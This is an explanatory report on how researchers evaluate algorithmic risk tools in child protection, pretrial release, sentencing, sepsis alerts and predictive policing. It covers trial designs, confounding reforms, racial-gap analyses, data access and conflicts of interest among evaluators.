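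*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accident to estimate the model's effect. In the regression with the most controls, teams were about nine percentage points less likely to act on a low-risk report when they used the score. There was no clear change for high-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the early months and then weakened, even though recorded use of the score increased.

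This would have been almost as good as a randomized trial if morning and afternoon meetings had been alike in every other way, but they were not. After the launch, teams acted on 48% of reports in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, the opposite of what one would expect from a tool that reduces responses. The gap may have existed before the launch, but the researchers could not separate the two kinds of meeting in the earlier data because the timestamps were unreliable. They therefore could not subtract the old gap from the new one, as a difference-in-differences analysis does. The paper presents its main estimate as such an analysis but later says that the timestamps made one impossible.

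The results tables give the effects of using the score, which was optional, so the teams that used it may have differed from those that did not. The paper also concludes that the tool shifted cases towards the less intrusive response, but in the regression with the most controls, nearly all of the nine-point fall for low-risk reports came from fewer family assessments. Formal investigations fell by only about one point. The study is suggestive evidence that the tool had a modest effect, but weaker evidence about what that effect was.

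Haim and Vaithianathan suggest several reasons the effects might have faded. Staff may have stopped taking the score seriously, or the model may have become less accurate. Staff may also have absorbed the tool's lessons and applied them without looking at the score, which would reflect well on the tool but look the same in the data. Because staff signed up for meetings according to their own schedules, what they learned in the morning could have improved their decisions in the afternoon, shrinking the difference between the two. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers call this kind of learning unlikely because each person attended only a few meetings a month.

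### When learning reaches the comparison cases

Evaluators call it contamination when an intervention affects the cases meant to show what happens without it. Suppose a judge who has never seen a risk score makes the right decision in 70% of cases, and seeing the score raises this to 80%. In a trial, the judge sees the score in a random half of cases. After a few months, the judge has noticed which kinds of defendants score high, and now gets 76% right even when the score is hidden. The trial measures a four-point difference, although the tool has improved decisions by ten points in one half of cases and six in the other. Adding more cases would make the four-point estimate more precise but would not correct it. The Dane County commissioner who thought he had become better at guessing the scores may have been an example.

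Partial exposure can also change how much attention a judge pays to the scores that are visible. Raji and Liu model this with a quantity they call responsiveness, the probability that a judge who disagrees with a recommendation follows it anyway. In one version, judges take the tool more seriously the more often they see it:

J = b + ap

A judge's responsiveness to the tool is J = b + ap, where b is its starting level, p is the share of the judge's cases that come with a score, and a is the strength of the exposure effect. If the share of defendants the tool would detain exceeds the judge's by ρ, showing the score raises detention by ρJ in the cases where the judge sees it. Full adoption means p = 1, so a trial that shows scores in half of each judge's cases underestimates the effect of full adoption by aρ/2.

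In another version, a judge can act on only so many warnings and becomes less responsive as high-risk scores accumulate. If γ is the share of scores that are high-risk, responsiveness is b − aγp, and the same trial now overestimates the effect of full adoption by aργ/2. The table uses the invented values b = 0.5, a = 0.4, γ = 0.5 and ρ = 10 percentage points.

| Share of each judge's cases with a score | Measured rise in detention if exposure builds attention | Measured rise in detention if warnings exhaust attention |
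|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 9.0 points | 3.0 points |

Within each column, the tool and the judges are the same in every row. The estimate changes only because the researchers chose to show the score in a different share of cases.

Raji and Liu also ran simulations with data from the Dane County trial, replacing the real decision-maker with several imaginary judges. In the version where judges become more attentive as they see more scores, changing how the scored cases were divided among them altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The researchers programmed the judges to behave this way, so the results show how much a trial's design could matter but don't establish that it mattered in Dane County.

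Imai and colleagues tested whether scores in earlier cases influenced later decisions in the Dane County data, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share with a score the same, so it might detect the influence of the previous case but not a general habit that comes from seeing scores half the time. To detect that habit, researchers would have to vary the share of cases with scores between judges.

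A simple design is to give some judges a score in every case and others none. This prevents judges from applying what they learn from the scores to the comparison cases, provided the judges don't teach one another. But the precision of the estimate then depends mainly on the number of judges.

Judges who know that researchers are recording their decisions may consult the score more conscientiously than they will once the study ends. Randomizing judges into two groups doesn't remove this effect from the comparison, because only one group has a score to consult.

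### Starting and stopping at different times

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a trial design that directly measures changes in how people use a tool. In an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, sites start using a tool at different, randomly chosen times. The paper's "stepped double wedge" randomizes individual decision-makers and adds groups who have the tool at first and lose it at different times. Some people always have the tool, and others never do. The figures below are invented results for doctors in the third month of such a trial.

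| Group | Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Correct decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | 74% |
| Never | No tool | No tool | 70% |
| Starting | No tool | Tool | 78% |
| Stopping | Tool | No tool | 66% |

Comparing "always" with "never" gives the global effect, +4 points, which is all a conventional trial of the two groups would measure. The immediate effect, for doctors using the tool for the first time, is +8. The habituation effect, the difference between long-term users and new ones, is −4. The global effect is the sum of these two. Doctors who have just lost the tool do four points worse than those who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and a negative value suggests that relying on the tool has eroded the doctors' own skills.

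A hospital that knew only the global effect might conclude the tool was of limited use. But it helps new users twice as much, according to the other estimates, so the hospital might do better to retrain staff or show fewer alerts than to abandon it. The trial would not reveal whether long-term users had begun to ignore the tool or trust it too much. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out.

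Staggered starts can also distinguish fading use from changing circumstances. If τ is the global effect, δ the immediate effect and Δ the habituation effect, the change in the global effect between the first period and period t is

τ_t − τ_1 = (δ_t − δ_1) + Δ_t

Suppose Kentucky had introduced its requirement for some judges in 2011 and for others, chosen at random, in 2015. If the 2015 group had responded as strongly as the first group did at the start, the decline in the first group's response would have come from judges growing used to the tool. If the 2015 group had responded weakly, that would have suggested that changes in the courts or their cases caused the decline.

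Wang and Baiocchi also calculate the error from randomizing each decision separately. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, people see its advice in half of their cases, and full exposure makes them 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. In the long run, the trial understates the tool's effect on correct decisions by six points. If people instead learn to follow the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong, by 20 points each way, the trial understates the effect by ten points. If false alarms gradually reduce their trust, it overstates the effect. All these errors shrink as the share of cases with advice rises. The calculations leave out any learning that carries over to cases without advice. If that learning improved those decisions, it would reduce the measured difference further.

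The new design's main drawback is lower precision, because only a small group starts or stops at any one time. In simulations where people followed the tool more and more, the design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect with less total error than randomizing each decision if exposure strongly influenced behaviour, and about 3,700 if the influence was weak. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, most of them laboratory experiments, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the advice stopped.

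Hospitals pose further problems. Many trials there assign patients by something already in the record, such as whether a number is odd or even, but the new design needs software that keeps a separate schedule for each clinician and tracks their progress through it. One patient may see several clinicians on different schedules. Clinicians also tell one another whether the alerts are any good, and they compete for the same intensive-care beds, so an alert about one doctor's patient can affect the care another doctor's patient receives.

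Randomizing whole hospitals would reduce this interference but would require many hospitals. A trial with 12 monthly steps has 24 schedules, so it needs at least 24 hospitals, one for each schedule. The design also assumes that the algorithm does not change, so every hospital would have to keep the same version throughout the trial.

Some hospitals would also have to switch off a tool that their staff had come to rely on, and the hospitals that would not test Epic's sepsis model silently might object to this too. A trial without these stopping groups could still measure the immediate and habituation effects, but not whether doctors had lost skills.

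## When everything else changes at the same time

If an agency switches a tool on for everybody at once, evaluators can often only compare outcomes before and after. That comparison misleads if the baseline shifts, meaning that outcomes would have changed over the study period even without the tool. Outcomes may already have been rising or falling, another reform may have started in the same month, a pandemic may have intervened, or the mix of incoming cases may have changed.

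### One series, three answers

Suppose a child protection agency investigates 50% of the reports it receives. Over the next year, the share falls steadily to 44%. The agency then starts using a risk tool, and the share stays at 44% for another year.

| Method | Expected average without the tool | Actual average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the year before | 47% | 44% | −3 points |
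| Extend the old trend | 41% | 44% | +3 points |
| Extend the trend and adjust for a county without the tool | 43% | 44% | +1 point |

The before-after comparison assumes that the share would have gone back to 47%, the previous year's average, even though it was already down to 44% at launch. Extending the trend assumes that the share would have kept falling to 38%, for an average of 41%. The last method looks at a neighbouring county that never had the tool. In the year after the launch, that county's share was 2 points above its own old trend. If the cause would have raised the first agency's share by the same amount, the effect of the tool is

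(44 − 41) − 2 = 1

The agency's own records can't show which answer is right. A falling share has to level off eventually, and this one may have been about to when the agency started using the tool, in which case the true effect is zero. The neighbouring county is a useful comparison only if the same factors affected both places. If that county hired more investigators that year, subtracting its 2 points introduces an error.

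Comparing the two counties also makes the estimate less precise. If each county's deviation from its trend has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to +3.8 points.

Researchers call the method of extending a trend an interrupted time series. In its simplest form, they fit

Y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where Y is the outcome in month t, T is the month of launch, and D is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The old slope is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in slope is d. In the example, b is −0.5 points a month, c is zero and d is +0.5.

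### The first version of Allegheny County's tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool had a very similar history. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced it in August 2016. When somebody reports possible neglect, the tool uses county records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20, and call staff decide whether to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, so the score plays no part in those cases.

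*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It left out the months in between, when the software could score a family only if one of the children was already in the county's records. It measured the share of children investigated and how often an investigation seemed justified, meaning that the agency took further action or received another report within 60 days.

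| Measure | Before | After | Simple change | Average distance from the extended trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% | −2.0 points | about +6 points |
| Investigations that seemed justified | 42.9% | 46.6% | +3.8 points | about +8 points |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published slopes. The share of children investigated was falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before the launch and was almost flat afterward. Whether the tool led to more or fewer investigations depends on what would have happened to that decline without the tool.

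The decline is a weak basis for a forecast. The share had been roughly flat until the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania changed its child protection law and reports increased. The old trend is therefore estimated from only 19 months of data, during which the agency may still have been adjusting to the new law. The data are also consistent with a decline half as fast, which would reduce the estimated effect from six points to about two.

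The result for justified investigations is more convincing because every method shows an increase. After adjustment for the children's ages, family circumstances and risk scores, the increase was 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.8). The interrupted time series shows an immediate jump of 10.2 points, but the rate then fell by about half a point a month. By the end of the study it was probably close to its old average, although still above the level projected from the earlier trend.

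Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince attribute these changes to the tool "and associated policies", because the county had changed other things too. Staff used to have to visit any household with a child under seven before dismissing a report. The new rule applied to children under four, with some extra conditions. Call staff, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, also began recommending decisions. Meanwhile, the number of children in neglect reports rose from about 1,600 to 1,900 a month.

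The results by age give some clues about the visiting rule's effect. Among children whose reports the agency dismissed, the share with no new report within 60 days fell most at ages four to six, the group that had lost its automatic visits. The rule is a less obvious explanation for the rise in justified investigations, which was largest at ages seven to 12, but it could still have contributed because a visit covered the whole household, including older siblings.

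The workforce changed as well. Eleven call screeners handled at least 350 reports both before and after the launch, and the share of children they sent for investigation rose from 48.2% to 52.7%. Among the other screeners, it fell from 48.3% to 36.1%. The overall fall of two points therefore hides large changes in opposite directions. New staff may have had different habits, or the two groups may have handled different kinds of reports.

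The study is reasonable evidence that investigations became somewhat better targeted after the county introduced the tool and the new rules together, but it does not establish how much of the improvement came from the score.

### A new version, a three-year gap and COVID-19

Allegheny County had already replaced its model by the time the first evaluation of that model came out in March 2019. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) lists the updates to the tool and the other changes that a later evaluation had to deal with.

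| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | County launches the tool and reduces automatic home visits |
| November 2016 | Tool can score a report if anyone in it, child or adult, appears in county records |
| November 2018 | New model, with default decisions for the highest and lowest scores |
| March 2019 | Investigations that reach day 60 no longer lead automatically to services |
| July 2019 | Model gets new data and new weights; more families with open cases get full investigations |
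| October 2019 | Default against investigation covers more families |
| March 2020 | COVID-19 disrupts schools, courts and social services |

The March 2019 change directly altered how an outcome was measured. Until then, a family counted as accepted for services if the investigation reached the 60-day limit, and afterwards it counted as not accepted. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince excluded the cases that reached day 60, which were only 0.5% of neglect investigations and 2.1% of abuse investigations.

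They compared referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had any tool, with those from late October 2019 to early October 2020. Because the two periods were more than three years apart, they did not project the earlier trend forward this time. They adjusted the figures below for family characteristics, risk scores and the pandemic, and used abuse referrals as a second comparison.

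| Outcome | Neglect investigations | Abuse investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Family accepted for services | 40.0% to 32.0% (−8.0 points) | 20.4% to 16.6% (−3.8 points) |
| Child removed from home within 180 days | 8.0% to 5.3% (−2.7 points) | 4.4% to 2.9% (−1.5 points) |

The removal rate fell by 1.2 percentage points more after neglect investigations, where the tool had helped to choose the cases, than in the comparison group, but both rates fell by a third. If other policies and the pandemic reduced every removal rate by the same number of points, the tool may have reduced removals further. If they reduced every rate by the same proportion, there is no sign that the tool had any effect. Both assumptions are plausible, so this comparison can't establish whether the tool reduced removals.

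Even the 1.2-point difference is uncertain. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval from a fall of about 3.0 points to a rise of 0.6. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn against simply subtracting the change in abuse cases, because the tool may have affected later decisions about those families too.

The tool also changed which children were in the table. Under the new default, the agency investigated 82% of the highest-risk children, up from 51%. The unadjusted removal rate among those investigated fell from 12.3% to 9.3%. But staff would previously have passed over many of the added children, perhaps because something in the report was reassuring. Adding them can lower the removal rate without making any child safer. Among all the highest-risk children, investigated or not, the published counts imply a smaller fall, from 9.7% to 8.2%.

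The pandemic's effect is even harder to remove. The new version launched before the pandemic began, so there are no pandemic cases without the tool to compare against. If the analysis gives the pandemic months their own level, the main evidence of the version's overall effect comes from about 20 weeks of ordinary operation, from late October 2019 to mid-March 2020. Abuse referrals can help account for disruption that affected neglect and abuse cases equally, but school closures, for example, may have affected reports of the two differently.

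Fewer removals could also mean that the agency became less willing to remove children, which wouldn't necessarily make them safer. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the surrounding changes modestly improved a range of outcomes. The evidence that the combined changes helped is suggestive, but the effect of the new version alone is unknown.

### Racial gaps and a comparison group

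Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked the narrower question of whether the tool changed the gap between Black and white children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. The study covers about 80,000 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic.

Before the tool's launch, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a neglect referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points narrower. Comparing the gap before and after cancels out any trend that affected both groups equally, but not a reform or local change that affected one group more. In the yearly figures, the gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly reopened, although the improvement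 lasted among the highest-risk referrals.

For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also use abuse referrals as a comparison. They measured how the gap in removals within three months changed among neglect referrals, then subtracted the change among abuse referrals. Their simplest estimate, without controls, implies these changes in removal rates.

| Change after the launch, in percentage points | Black children | White children | Change in gap |
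|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals | −1.39 | +0.47 | −1.86 |
| Abuse referrals | +0.28 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Difference | | | −1.64 |

With controls, the difference was −1.7 points, about half the original gap. The gap among abuse referrals hardly changed, which is some evidence against a general shift in how the county treated Black and white families. But including these referrals doubled the standard error, and the interval runs from a narrowing of 3.5 points to a widening of 0.1. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

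Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no other change in screening or investigation coincided with the launch. That is hard to reconcile with the first evaluation, which describes new visiting rules and a larger role for call staff. Both changes concerned neglect referrals, so abuse referrals can't be used to measure their effect. The changes would bias the result only if they affected Black and white families differently, which is possible because the two groups differed in the number and ages of their children.

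The study also combines several versions of the tool. Suppose the first version, in use for about 28 months, narrowed the investigation gap by three points, and later versions, in use for the remaining ten months, had no effect. The study would report an average of about 2.2 points, which isn't the effect of any version. To compare families across years, the researchers calculated the score the July 2019 model would have given each one. This makes the risk groups consistent, but staff saw scores from older models for most of the study.

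An agency could keep one version of the model unchanged until an evaluation ends, but it would be using a model it knows how to improve. Evaluators could instead treat each update as a new launch, which would leave fewer cases for each estimate. A study of all versions together is still useful to a county that wants to know whether maintaining such a tool has been worthwhile, provided future updates resemble past ones.

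### What a narrower gap means

The disparity results can also be read less favourably. In the first evaluation, the share of investigations that seemed justified rose from 39% to 46% among white children and stayed at 47% among Black children. Almost all the improvement may have gone to white families, or the county may have been opening unnecessary investigations of white families more often and the tool corrected this. Both readings rely on the agency's own later actions to show which investigations were justified.

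A narrower gap may also reflect more intervention in white families as well as less in Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions improved for both groups. As evidence, they count cases in which the county dismissed a report without investigating and then removed a child within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of neglect referrals involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. But this is a simple before-after comparison, and abuse referrals can't be used to check it because the county investigates all of them.

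Nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group, so a change in a racial gap can be ambiguous, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out. Narrowing the gap could leave some children without help if it partly reflected a real difference in need, but corrects an injustice if it reflected biased decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, as measured by later removals. In that comparison, the gap in investigations fell from about 9 or 10 points to about 6 or 7.

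Other critics object to the data used to calculate the score. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, and its *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* describes how a parent's use of county mental health services could raise the family's score. The group argues that such records cast permanent suspicion on parents with disabilities, who cannot have the records removed. A narrower racial gap does not answer this objection, since the tool could reduce one disparity and increase another.

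HRDAG also lists race among the factors in the score, while Rittenhouse and colleagues state that the model does not use it. Leaving race out would not make the score independent of race, because poverty and past contact with public agencies differ between racial groups. But a score that rates Black families as riskier on average can still reduce disparities in decisions if staff were treating those families even more harshly without it. The field evaluations compare the county's decisions before and after the tool was introduced, while an audit of the score examines whether its inputs are fair.

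### Bail reform in Mecklenburg County

Allegheny's evaluators could compare different kinds of referral, while researchers in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, could compare different steps of the same process. In June 2014, the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the tool later tested in the Dane County trial. At about the same time, it trained magistrates, judges and court staff in how to make release decisions, and new leaders soon made further changes.

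Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, used nearly 94,000 cases from 2012 to 2015. They projected the trends from before June 2014 forward and focused on people arrested in December 2014, six months into the reform. Judges and magistrates set money bail in 40.4% of those cases, compared with the 51.1% projected from the earlier trend.

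Most of the change came at the first hearing, where a magistrate decides without the tool's report. The jail detention rate after these hearings was 57.3%, compared with a predicted 72.8%. Only people still in custody go on to a judge, who has the report. The training may have taught magistrates to assess risk in a way similar to the tool's method, even without a report on each defendant.

The report's effect on judges is harder to measure because, under the same reform, magistrates were releasing people who would previously have gone before a judge, which changed the judges' mix of cases. Redcross and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking at domestic violence cases, where state law generally leaves the first release decision to a judge. Money bail was set in 51.2% of those cases, only 2.8 percentage points below the trend.

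This suggests that the report itself made little difference, although judges may treat domestic violence cases differently. Judges had also been using another risk tool since 2011, so the study compares a new score with an old one. The effect might be larger in a county with no tool.

The reform's effect on public safety is less clear than its effect on bail. Among the December 2014 cases, 19.2% of defendants missed a court date, compared with a predicted 18.5%, and 27.7% faced new charges while their case was open, compared with a predicted 25.3%. Redcross and colleagues describe no detectable effect on either outcome, but they did not report statistical significance because outcomes had varied so much from month to month before the reform. The data therefore don't show whether releasing more people was harmless or caused the extra charges.

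The time cases took to resolve also changed, and a defendant whose case closes sooner has less time to be charged with a new offence while it is open. Cases from December 2014 took 12 days longer to resolve than predicted, while those from a year later took 38 days less. To account for this, the researchers also counted new charges within one year of arrest. That rate was 41.9%, compared with a predicted 39.8%, so the longer cases do not seem to explain the difference.

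### Separating an alert from the training around it

Hospitals face the same problem if they introduce a sepsis alert with staff training, a response team or a new treatment routine. These invented death rates among sepsis patients show why the alert's effect may not be a single number.

| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 20% | 19.5% |
| Extra training | 18% | 17% |

If a hospital introduces an alert and nurse training at the same time, its death rate might fall from 20% to 17%. Suppose the alert would have lowered the rate by half a percentage point without the training, but lowers it by a full point with the training, perhaps because trained nurses respond to it faster. A before-after study can't estimate either effect, because it only compares the hospital with neither change to the hospital with both. The San Diego comparison of sepsis deaths before and after an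 alert would have the same limitation if the hospital made any such changes at the same time.

In their second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince defend measuring the combined effect because agencies are unlikely to adopt a tool without accompanying changes. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to copy the whole program, but less helpful to one that could get two of the three points in this example by training its nurses without buying the software.

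To measure the alert's own effect, a hospital could train everybody first and then suppress the alert for a random half of patients. Later changes in staffing or treatment would then affect both halves. A trial of a similar risk score in Colorado child protection randomized access to the score in a comparable way. However, isolating the alert's effect would require many more patients. By the formula used for Dane County, detecting the combined fall from 20% to 17% takes about 2,600 sepsis patients in each group, while detecting the alert's share, from 18% to 17%, takes about 22,700.

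## Who controls the evidence about a risk tool

Researchers could study Allegheny County's tool because the county had stored years of records of referrals, decisions and removals and agreed to share them. Outside evaluators often have less data. They can analyse only what an agency or company has recorded, kept and chosen to release, and sometimes the company that decides what to release also sells the tool.

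### What an evaluator needs

When a university team studies whether a tool helps the court, agency or hospital that uses it, each missing record leaves a different question unanswered.

| Record | What nobody can work out without it |
|---|---|
| Version history | Which version had an effect, and whether the result applies to the current one |
| Inputs for each case | Whether the score reflects things staff had already noticed or done |
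| Thresholds and rules for turning scores into advice | Whether people just above and just below a cutoff fared differently |
| Every score issued, including low ones | How another cutoff would have performed, and whether the tool scored everyone |
| Who saw the score, and when | Whether the tool failed or nobody looked at it |
| Action taken | Whether the score changed any decisions |
| Outcomes, linked to the same people | Whether anyone was better off |

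Researchers can sometimes recalculate missing scores, but the results may not match the scores that staff saw. For a time, a technical fault caused Allegheny County's software to display some wrong scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, which found that call staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. The researchers needed both the displayed score and the correct one to find this.

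Even a complete log of which officials received a risk score may not show how they used it. In the Dane County bail trial, the commissioner who handled most of the hearings told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the score for missing court, paid little attention to the violence flag, and gave the recommendation less attention than the scores.

Storing both a tool's output and the final decision can reveal how often people depart from the tool. In WISeR, a pilot run by Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health technology blog, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests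 that the AI had not. Nobody could have calculated this if Medicare had kept only the final decisions. The public learned of problems in the pilot because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

### A secret formula in court

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge still cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

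Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if they observe certain limits. One limit is that judges must receive written warnings, including, as eDiscovery Daily reported, that the company has used the tool's proprietary status to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.

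A defendant challenging one score has a strong reason to ask for the formula, but an evaluator with thousands of cases can learn a lot about the tool's accuracy without it. An expert witness for Loomis complained that the court didn't know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Whichever population the company had used, researchers with Wisconsin scores and reoffending records could check whether the scores were accurate there, although they would still lack outcomes for people in prison.

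The risk tool's formula would help evaluators explain what they found. It could show, for instance, that the score gave heavy weight to past convictions, which the judge had already considered. It would also show whether a change in the scores came from a change in the software or in the defendants.

Measuring how COMPAS affected sentences would require comparable cases in which judges had no score. The formula and the scores alone would not show the effect. The judge later said he had used the assessment only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If that were true in every case, COMPAS would have no effect on sentencing. But nobody can check such a statement in a single case, and judges may be wrong about their own reasons.

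### Records that hospitals hold

Epic's sepsis model is also proprietary, but hospitals that run it can store its scores alongside their patients' records. With little more than this data, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the first version was much less accurate than Epic had reported. Kamran and colleagues also knew that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which helped them explain their results.

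These tests used data from hospitals that ran the model. Researchers elsewhere would need such a hospital to cooperate, and its contract with the vendor could prevent that. A vendor might forbid its customers to publish performance figures or insist on approving them first. Hospitals can also use contracts to get information about a tool. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require details of its training data, validation and monitoring when they buy it, and again each time the vendor updates the model.

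Privacy law also restricts access, but to protect the patients, families and defendants in the records. American hospitals can share identifiable records for research under certain conditions, such as approval by an ethics board. But linking those records to arrests, deaths or school results may require several agencies to agree, and the links become less reliable if an agency removes names and birth dates first. Suppose 20% of people have a bad outcome both with and without the tool. If researchers can link 95% of these outcomes in the group without the tool and 90% in the group with it, the recorded rates are 19% and 18%, and the tool appears to have reduced harm even though it had no effect.

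Deleting old records protects people but removes evidence. Allegheny County's data contain no abuse referrals from before 2015, so Rittenhouse and colleagues had less than two years of referrals from before the tool's launch for comparison. In March 2018, Wisconsin began removing criminal cases that end in dismissal or acquittal from its online court records after two years. Anyone who tried to repeat the Dane County trial using those records would lack these cases and any missed court dates in them.

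Disclosure rules can't help when the records were never made. Before Allegheny County had a risk tool, call staff could look up a family's history, but the county had no way to confirm whether they had. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much of the tool's effect comes from the score and how much from making staff consult information that was already available to them.

### Disclosure rules for clinical algorithms

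As of early December 2026, US rules require many software companies to tell hospitals how their prediction tools work, but that requirement ends on December 28.

A federal transparency requirement for predictive AI has applied to federally certified health-record software since January 2025. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind for such software. For each tool, the developer must provide 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

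The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a rule called HTI-5 in October 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their tools. ONC scaled back other parts of its original plan, cutting 14 of the program's 60 criteria instead of 34, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the December 28 date in its review of the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

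Nonalgorithmic summarizes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee the tools. This is a good objection because low use at the bedside is weak evidence about whether the information helps a hospital choose a tool or check a vendor's claims. The blog also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them at the federal level.

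Outside evaluators lose less than hospitals do. When ONC adopted the requirement, Healthcare Dive reported that it would give access to "a limited set of identified users". The requirement covers the developer's description of a tool, but not the scores, actions and outcomes recorded for individual patients. A hospital could compare the developer's accuracy figures with its own records, but the rule gave a university team without a hospital partner no right to those records.

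### Evaluators with a stake in the result

The people with the best access to a tool's records are often those who built it. The most favourable field evidence for PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, comes from a study whose authors include the company's two founders. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, tested the company's algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions on a total of 510 days. Each day, the algorithm and a police crime analyst separately chose 20 squares, each 150 metres wide, for every 12-hour shift. After both had chosen, a random draw decided which map the officers would receive. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two.

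The researchers also compared the algorithm's predictions with the analysts' in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, without giving either set to officers. The algorithm's squares captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares. In the field, patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4% "as a function of patrol time". The estimated effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

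The random draw makes this a fair comparison of the maps, but the 7.4% figure also depends on how long officers spent in the squares, which nobody randomized. Officers went there when they had spare time, and they probably had less of it on days with more crime. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrols even if the patrols prevented nothing.

This should affect both maps, so it doesn't easily explain a stronger relationship under the algorithm's map. But a significant result for one map and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the maps differ. If the two effects were 7.4% and 3.5%, each with an invented standard error of 3 points, only the first would be significant. The 3.9-point difference between them would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, so it would not be significant.

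Five of the paper's seven authors, including PredPol's two founders, held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police forces in the study. The paper discloses the stock and everyone's employers. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study "very rigorous" and the method "effective" in *Micro Places*, an entry in its catalogue of policing research, but the R Street Institute argues that the financial stake makes the result less convincing.

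A stake in the result doesn't make it wrong. The researchers' interests could hardly have affected which map the random draw selected, but they could have influenced later choices, such as how to model patrol time and which comparison to emphasize. Judging whether they did requires checking those choices, and other trials provide little help. R Street Institute cites the Shreveport trial as evidence that more rigorous tests produce more modest findings, but that trial's estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 7.4% reduction, and Shreveport's police were using a model they had built themselves.

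Two of the three researchers who studied racial gaps in child protection in Allegheny County had helped build the county's risk tool. They disclose this, and add that they still work with the county and that nobody commissioned the analysis. There are practical reasons for designers to take part in such studies. They understand the data and have the model, which Rittenhouse and colleagues needed to calculate scores for families from before the tool existed. Excluding everyone with a connection to a tool could leave nobody able to study it, and the same problem arises with AI companies' records. Designers also don't always report lasting success. Vaithianathan, who helped build the Allegheny tool, co-wrote the study of morning and afternoon meetings, in which the effects of a similar score faded.

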